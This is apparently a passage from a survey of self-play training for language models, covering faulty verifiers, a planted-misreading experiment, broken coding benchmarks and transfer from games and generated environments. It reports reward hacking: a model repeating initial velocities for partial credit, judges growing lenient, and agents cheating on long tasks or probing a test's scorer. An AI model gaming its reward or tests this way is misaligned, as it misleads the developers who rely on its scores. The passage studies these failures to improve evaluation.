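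False positives caused more trouble. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer, but also accepts any wrong answer that contains a certain word. If 5% of wrong answers contain the word, J is 0.95, but it falls to zero if the model learns to use the word every time. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

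The difference between "Certainly" and "python" came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. A model that opened with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while one that mentioned Python wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and fell to 0.6% with the "python" fault, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

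Egashira and colleagues then tested many three-word phrases. Training collapsed when the rewarded phrase was common at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers. When such a phrase was rare, the model usually stopped using it before it could learn to exploit it. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more damage, probably because it trained the model to aim too high or too low.

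A model trained through self-play can exploit its scoring in the same way. *PhysEvolve* (2026) describes a system that generated physics problems and gave partial credit for close answers. When asked to predict how objects would move, the model earned an average reward of 0.373 without giving any exact answers in 100 rounds. It had learned to repeat the objects' initial velocities, which were often close enough to earn credit.

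Judge models are vulnerable too. In Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play made a judge accept more wrong answers while the model's accuracy hardly changed. Zhou recommends having the judge answer each problem itself before considering the model's answer, so that it accepts wrong answers only on problems it would get wrong itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) warns that when the judge and learner share weights, training can raise the reward simply by making the judge more lenient.

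Not every systematic fault leads to reward hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with incomplete sets of code tests and found that wrong programs that passed the tests didn't become more common. Nearly half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few predictable tasks. These problems didn't show up in the average result because the model hadn't learned a general way to exploit them.

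### Testing self-play with a planted misreading

A code executor can't correct a misunderstanding that is already in the code. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this by teaching Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most *n*" as "less than *n*" and to count "the *k*-th smallest" from zero. In the list 3, 5, 5, 8, for example, three numbers are at most 5, but the trained model would count only one.

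In each round of self-play, the researchers asked the model for 3,000 tasks. For each task, the model wrote a one-sentence description, a program to carry it out and an input. Either that program or a second one supplied the answer key. The model then attempted each task eight times, seeing only the description and the input, and trained on some of the answers that matched the key.

A task has to pass three gates to correct a misreading directly:

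- **Generation:** The model must write a task on which the right reading and the misreading give different answers.
- **Key:** The answer key must contradict the misreading. To teach the right reading, the key must also be correct.
- **Pass band:** Between one and seven of the eight attempts must match the key. If none match, there is no correct example to learn from. If all eight match, the loop discards the task as too easy.

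Chauhan and colleagues compared answer keys from the model's own program with answer keys from a program that the original model wrote for the same description before it had learned the misreading. A control version never practised the misread phrases. The table shows how often, after three rounds, the model correctly answered held-out "at most" problems that distinguish the two readings.

| Run | Before self-play | Own program | Independent program | No practice on the phrase |
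|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong misreading, first run | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Strong misreading, second run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Weaker misreading, first run | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Weaker misreading, second run | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The model's own programs gave the wrong count on all 1,302 "at most" tasks that the researchers could check in three sampled rounds. Python ran the programs correctly, but they computed the wrong quantity. The interpreter is an external evaluator of what code does, but an answer key computed from the learner's code can still contain the learner's mistakes.

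Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own programs were almost certain to fail, because they had trained the model to write the misreading into its code. The success of the independent key is more informative but probably a best case. The researchers knew that the original model rarely misread "at most", whereas a developer usually wouldn't know which errors to look for.

Running the code did correct mistakes about Python itself. Python rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, so it rounds 54.5 to 54. The original model answered about 61% of questions that tested this rule incorrectly. Three rounds of training with answers obtained by running the code reduced the error rate to 4% in both runs.

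### When a correct key isn't enough

The independent key helped much less with "the *k*-th smallest". In the first strong-misreading run, the key was correct for 395 of the 428 tasks that the researchers could check in the opening round, but the pass band admitted only one task about the phrase. The model almost never gave the right answer, so there was almost nothing to reinforce. A model that answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts. After six rounds, the model still gave the misread answer 96% of the time.

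With "at most", a few correct answers early on could lead to more. In the same run, the number of admitted tasks about the phrase rose from 9 to 38 and then 76 in the first three rounds. But early counts didn't predict how fast a run would improve, because the run that started with the fewest admitted tasks improved the most.

### Correcting one mistake and learning another

Chauhan and colleagues found that models that had learned the right answer on the test problems often hadn't learned the right rule. They tested neighbouring cases, on which the old misreading already gave the right answer. For example, "less than 10" and "at most 10" give the same count if 10 isn't in the list.

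On these neighbouring cases, the corrected models increasingly counted too many numbers. In the first strong-misreading run, the share of answers that were too high rose from 7% to 38% after three rounds and 46% after six. In one answer, the model listed "the prices at most 16" and included 17. The model seemed to have learned to include the next number above the limit, especially when it was only one higher. It didn't overcount when the list had no number above the limit.

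After six rounds, the model correctly answered 88% of the questions where the old misreading gives a wrong answer. But on neighbouring cases, its correct answers fell from 37 to 23 out of 50, counting only its most likely answer to each. A test made only of the first kind of question would miss this decline.

The tasks gave the model little reason to learn the true rule. Of 10,924 "at most" tasks in the runs with an independent key, only four had a list that didn't contain the limit. In the rest, the rule "count up to the next number at or above the limit" gave the same answer. Training also included some correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. In 11% of the selected answers that the researchers could analyse, the model listed a number above the limit but still gave the right count.

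The researchers tried to fix this by asking the model to write tasks without the limit. None of the 2,061 checkable tasks it wrote left out the limit. Instead, the model often changed the description, for example by stating that "the cap value itself does not count". That made the misreading correct for the new task, so even an independent program gave the same answer as the misreading. The original model left out the limit in 27% of its tasks on the same topics, but it sometimes changed the description too.

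An automatic filter missed the problem because it treated the limit as absent whenever the two programs agreed, but they also agreed when the description excluded the limit. Chauhan and colleagues found the mistake only when they looked at the inputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training on real neighbouring cases would have taught the right rule.

The study is small, using one 4-billion-parameter model on one GPU, with two runs per condition. Each round on the misread phrases trained on only 76 to 466 examples. The independent key produced better results than the model's own in all four "at most" runs, but the size of the gain varied greatly. A similar overcorrection appeared for one Python rule, but it also appeared in a run that included no practice on that rule, so the answer key can't be the only cause.

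### Flawed tests in coding benchmarks

Researchers can also misjudge a model because the test is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, and a model passes if its changes satisfy the project's tests. In OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts.

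They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions that differed in some detail. For example, one set of tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, so a solution without a function of that exact name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description didn't mention. In OpenAI's example from a mathematics library, the description explained one fault but the tests also required fixes for two others.

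The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the engineers selected problems that a strong model found difficult. But it represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If none of them were solvable as written, even a perfect programmer would score no more than 84%.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. If 30% of tasks rejected every solution and the rest worked perfectly, the benchmark would have a J of 0.7. Two models that could solve 60% and 80% of sound tasks would score 42% and 56%, reducing the difference from 20 points to 14. Rerunning the benchmark wouldn't help, because the same tasks would reject every solution each time.

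Sometimes the disagreement is over what should count as success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

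The way researchers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, succeeding honestly in 40, cheating in 30 and failing in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if researchers exclude the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These tasks are beyond the model's time horizon at the first rate but within it at the other two.

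How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the measurement. If the purpose is to learn how much honest work the model can do, cheating should count as failure. But some of those attempts might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible, so counting them as failures may understate the model's ability. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents taking a test had tried to find out how its scorer worked.

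### Protecting the evaluator

Using a different model to write the answer key helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the original model. In Chauhan and colleagues' experiment, the original model naturally misread "the *k*-th smallest" in 5% to 34% of the tasks it was supposed to check. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind may achieve little, and developers need to measure how often the judges make the same errors.

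To find out whether training has taught the right rule, researchers need to test cases that the old, mistaken rule got wrong and similar cases that it got right. They should also check directly that the inputs have the intended property, instead of relying on a task's label or on agreement between programs.

Audits are most useful when they cover the model's current answers. Reading 100 accepted answers gives a 63% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of them, but once training has taught the model to exploit that fault, nearly all accepted answers may be affected. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting false-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training. A small targeted audit can also help. One study they cite used 16 sample programs per task to find weak tests, and fixing the 18 worst test sets removed about half of the undeserved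 passes.

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a less reliable guide to how much a model will improve in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics verifier that was far more accurate than the standard one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

The score that guides training shouldn't be the only measure of progress. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this every ten steps was enough to prevent accuracy from levelling off too low, but when the fault had caused a collapse, they needed to do it every other step. Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour that triggered the fault while also learning to answer correctly. The faulty checker still accepted nearly everything, so only the perfect one could show that the models were improving.

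## How far do gains in bounded domains carry beyond them?

Even a checker that makes no mistakes covers only the tasks it can mark. Few people need a language model to play three-card poker or predict what short Python programs print, but developers use such tasks because they hope the practice will improve the model's reasoning elsewhere. In Absolute Zero, training on coding tasks improved the model's reasoning in mathematics. Evidence that gains carry over is stronger when the test differs more from the training tasks.

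### Three small games and eight benchmarks

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play three games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a two-player game with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation. The same model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and other academic subjects. As a control, they trained other copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

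| Model | Average before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play gave every model its best average benchmark score. Training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse. Training against a fixed language model raised benchmark scores at first, but they then levelled off, even as the win rate against one such opponent rose from 0 to 62.5%.

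Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games did. A three-card game seems unlikely to teach a model that much mathematics, so the training probably drew out abilities the model already had. The first three models in the table are base models, which have had little training in answering questions, and they gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The last two had already received further training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

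The game results fit this explanation. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the base model won an average of 18.7% of its matches across six games, and self-play on three of those games raised the average to 59.5%. But an instruction-tuned model that hadn't trained on any of the games won 57.6%. At tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, the base model did worse than a player choosing moves at random, perhaps because it often broke the rules or didn't follow the required format.

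SPIRAL argues that the games taught reusable habits of reasoning. GPT-4.1 labeled the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, and calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These labels show that the same habits appeared in both games and mathematics, but not that the games caused them or that the habits raised the scores.

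A failure during SPIRAL's training gives better evidence that written reasoning mattered. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so SPIRAL compares each result with the average for the same game and side. Without this adjustment, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the adjustment, the model kept reasoning at length and its score rose from 40% to 47%.

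### Are the games responsible?

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) had less success when they later repeated the experiment in *Stratagem*, running SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's score on AMC-23, a mathematics competition, fell from 50% before training to 45% after it, whereas the original paper had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so the fall amounts to two problems and could easily be chance, but 45% is still about two standard errors below the original result.

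Feng and colleagues suspect that winning teaches a model facts that are useful only in the game, such as "King beats Queen". In their own method, GPT-4 scores the reasoning in each game, and training reinforces a win less if the reasoning depends on the game's details. A model trained this way scored 60% on AMC-23. They tested SPIRAL as a rival to their method, which also benefits from a stronger model's judgement.

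Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative comparison in *GameSmith*. They had a language model write new games by filling in templates based on SPIRAL's three games. The new games couldn't alter the code that assigns rewards and hides private information. A second model, from a different family, then wrote its own version of each game from the same description. If the two versions ever gave different results in test play, Li and colleagues rejected the game. This produced 26 new games, and changes to their rules, size and notation brought the collection to 336 variants.

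Qwen3-4B-Base first learned by imitating Qwen3-32B, and Li and colleagues varied what the larger model was doing. They then measured the smaller model's average on 13 benchmarks:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating play in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitating reasoning on problems that aren't games | 60.8 |
| Imitating play in the larger collection of games | 62.5 |
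| The larger collection, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

The first two kinds of imitation used the same amount of data and gave almost the same result, so most of the gain seems to come from copying how the larger model reasons, regardless of topic. Adding more games to the original three raised the score by 1.9 points, and self-play raised it by another 2.4. These figures are a better estimate of what the games and self-play contributed than the total gain of 19.4 points.

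RLVE, presented at ICML 2026, tested variety on a larger scale. Its developers wrote 400 environments, which are programs that generate problems, check the answers and adjust the difficulty as the model improves. Training on all 400 raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 3.37 percentage points across six reasoning benchmarks. Continuing the model's original training instead added only 0.49 points, while using more than three times as much computation. The model was already among the strongest of its size at reasoning, so the gain is less likely to come just from learning how to answer questions.

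The result doesn't seem to hold for every model. In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained three larger models on RLVE's environments and tested them on eight benchmarks. The weakest model's average rose from 49.2 to 50.3, but the other two models' averages fell from 72.4 to 69.2 and from 71.0 to 69.5. Shi and colleagues suggest that a fixed collection of environments stops being useful once a model outgrows it. RLVE can make its problems harder, but it can't add new kinds.

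### Environments with four parts

Shi and colleagues' own system, EvoEnv, has the model write new environments as it trains. Each one is a Python program with four parts. For a simple sorting task, they would work as follows:

- The **sampler** picks some random numbers, such as 42, 7 and 19.
- The **oracle** computes the reference answer, 7, 19, 42.
- The **renderer** turns the numbers into a question for the solver.
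- The **checker**, which Shi and colleagues call a scorer, compares the solver's answer with the reference.

A model can write a program that sorts any list correctly even if the model itself makes mistakes on long lists. That one program can therefore supply any number of problems with reliable answers.

In other tasks, the answer is hard to find but easy to check. In one of EvoEnv's examples, the task is to choose numbers from 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13 that add up to 21. The example answer is 8 and 13, but 3, 8 and 10 also work. The checker has to add up the numbers in each answer, because comparing the answer with 8 and 13 would reject a correct solution.

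Before an environment enters training, fixed tests confirm that its code runs, that it produces varied problems, and that its checker accepts the reference answer but rejects altered ones. The solver must then answer some but not all of eight sample problems correctly. These tests and the Python interpreter remain separate from the learner.

The fixed tests can't establish whether the program solves the problem as stated. The model itself reviews each environment three times for this kind of mistake, and a single rejection excludes the environment. The review doesn't affect the reward for writing environments, so training doesn't directly reward code that fools the reviewer. But a mistake could still get through if the model misreads the problem both when writing the code and when reviewing it. Chauhan and colleagues found such a misreading in programs their model wrote.

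EvoEnv raised the three models' averages on the eight outside benchmarks by 3.9, 2.4 and 2.2 points. For the strongest model, more than half of the gain came from three benchmarks that Shi and colleagues ran only once, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

They also tested the weakest model on 50 RLVE environments that it hadn't seen. Its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 80.4%, while its average score in training fell from 0.88 to 0.61 because the problems it wrote for itself were getting harder.

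EvoEnv wrote 840 environments in 100 training steps, and 68% of them involved number theory. The model built new domains, but mostly in an area where a short program can check the answer.

### SPADE's designer and its hints

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses environments that respond over several turns, such as a word-guessing game or a set of simulated software tools. The same model designs the environments and solves them. As designer, it writes the whole environment, including the rules and the checker, along with a hint that mustn't reveal the answer.

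Part of the designer's reward is the amount by which the hint raises the solver's average score. In one environment, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a difference of 0.35. The difference is small if the task is easy without the hint or impossible even with it. The other 60% of the reward favours environments that the solver wins about half the time.

SPADE has less protection against faulty checkers than EvoEnv, because its games only have to run without errors to enter training. Rewarding useful hints may not solve this problem, since a hint that contains the same mistake as the checker would also raise the score. The Python interpreter and a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents remain outside the learner, and the designer sees a sample of these documents whenever it writes new games.

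SPADE tested the models on eight held-out benchmarks. Four are exams in competition mathematics, science and programming. The other four are computer-generated reasoning puzzles, which are closer to the training games. The table gives the average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each group.

| Training | Exams | Puzzles | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 38.3 | 50.2 |
| RLVE's environments | 59.8 | 46.3 | 53.0 |
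| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 62.4 | 43.6 | 53.0 |
| Full SPADE | 65.1 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| SPADE without the documents | 63.3 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| SPADE without designer training or a memory of past environments | 59.5 | 21.5 | 40.5 |

SPADE's overall gain of 8.1 points averages a gain of 13.2 on the puzzles and 2.9 on the exams. With RLVE, puzzle scores rose by 8 points and exam scores fell by 2.4, so the rise in its overall average came entirely from the puzzles, the tasks closest to training. SPADE's figures are probably a little too high, because its developers used these benchmarks to choose the best saved version from each run.

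Without the documents, the designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, and a measure of variety fell from 68 effectively different environments per 100 to 4. Liu, Qi and colleagues had proposed bringing outside material into self-play loops but had not tested it, and this result is some evidence that it helps. The last row of the table is harder to interpret because two components were missing at once.

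The gains from training with simulated software tools also depended on how closely the test resembled the training. The largest gain, 13.9 points, was on a benchmark whose tasks are structured much like SPADE's environments. On two other tool-use benchmarks, the gains were 5.7 and 3.6 points.

### Exploring a world someone else built

Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) give the learner less freedom in *Explorer-Zero*. The model writes tasks for an existing environment but can't change how the environment works. They used text-based simulations of a household (ALFWorld) and of science experiments (ScienceWorld), and a collection of simulated phone and computer applications (AppWorld).

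The proposer first explores and then carries out a task of its own. In the household, it might pick up an apple, cool it in the fridge and put it on a table. The system saves the state of the environment after each stage, and the proposer describes the task in words. The solver starts from the same point and sees only the description. It earns the full reward of 1 for reaching the final state, or a partial reward for reaching some of the earlier saved states.

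The environment is still external to the learner, and every task is possible because the proposer has already done it. But the saved states don't show whether the task description is accurate. A filter checks that the objects or applications named in the description appeared in the proposer's attempt, but this wouldn't catch an instruction to put the apple in the wrong place.

Liu, Belli and colleagues measured success on separate tasks using the benchmarks' own tests. The AppWorld results are for a 30-billion-parameter model, and the other results are for a 4-billion-parameter model.

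| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Self-written tasks | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Self-written, then human-written | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Self-written tasks nearly matched human-written ones in AppWorld, whose creators spent five months generating its data. The models in the last row also received 200 more training steps, so their results don't establish that starting with self-written tasks is better in itself.

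These gains are much larger than SPADE's or EvoEnv's, but the tests were closer to the training, since they used the same kinds of household, laboratory and applications that the models had practised in. Explorer-Zero shows that a model can prepare itself for people's tasks in a familiar environment, but leaves open whether the skill would help in an unfamiliar one.

### When there is no exact checker

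Reliable answers can also come from text that people have written. In *SPICE* (2025), one model plays both proposer and solver, but only the proposer sees the source document. It writes a question about the document, and the solver has to answer without reading it. For example, the proposer could read a history of a bridge, ask when the bridge opened, and use the date in the text as the answer key.

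When the proposer bases its questions on a document, the answer key comes from outside the model, provided that the document is right and the proposer interprets it correctly. This makes self-play possible in subjects where code can't check the answers, but the questions still need definite answers, which rules out tasks such as writing a short story.

J-Zero, a system for open-ended tasks, trains a challenger, a solver and a judge model together. Training can change how the judge scores stories or essays as well as the writing itself, so the judge isn't an external evaluator. To show that the writing had improved, the developers would need human readers or a separate, fixed judge.

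Even fixed judges can be easy to mislead. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on 150 examples designed to expose bias related to length, formatting or tone. Their average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers. On the examples involving length, GPT-4o-mini was right only 24% of the time.

When Yu and colleagues gave the judges a rubric, a written list of what to look for, their average accuracy rose to between 64% and 84%. The judges would presumably do better on ordinary answers, since the researchers had chosen examples likely to fool them. But training could make a model's later answers more like these examples. A rubric also has to suit the task, and someone has to decide what belongs in it.

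Most of the gains reported above avoid this problem because they were measured on final tests with answer keys or automatic checks. They show that practice on one kind of checkable task can help with another, but they provide little evidence about tasks where people have to judge the result.

### Can games cover the goals people care about?

Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has founded Ineffable Intelligence, a company whose strategy depends on learning in simulations. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should learn less from human data and more from their own experience. The best example in their favour is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and beat a version of AlphaGo that had used them.

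Yu and colleagues are more cautious. Most studies in their survey of self-play research on language models concern subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. They point out that nobody has a reliable formula for the quality of creative writing or the importance of a scientific discovery. In science, useful feedback is rare and often late, and the right standard may become clear only after many experiments.

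Simulation doesn't remove this difficulty, because someone still has to decide how to score the results. Silver's side has a reasonable reply when a goal has measurable results. A trial can show whether a drug helps patients, even if nobody can specify in advance what makes a good drug. But trials are slow, and developers would have to keep checking a faster simulation against real patients.

Schaul suggests having an agent play many narrow language games rather than using a single score for everything. Each game would have its own rules for exchanging text and its own way of keeping score, and a meta-critic would decide which games were worth playing. A reliable score is easier to write for one narrow game than for good reasoning in general, and a wide range of games would help keep the agent's experience varied.

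The results on variety give this idea some support. Cutting SPADE's curriculum from six types of reasoning to two lowered the average on the eight benchmarks from 58.3 to 53.7. GameSmith's larger collection of games also did better than SPIRAL's three, though by a smaller margin.

The meta-critic is the harder part because it would have to judge whether success across all these games was leading towards something people wanted. This is Schaul's feedback condition applied to the games as a whole. EvoEnv and SPADE can reject games that are too easy, too hard or too similar to earlier ones, but they can't assess whether a new game is worth learning. People made that judgment when they chose SPADE's six types of reasoning and the benchmarks for measuring success.
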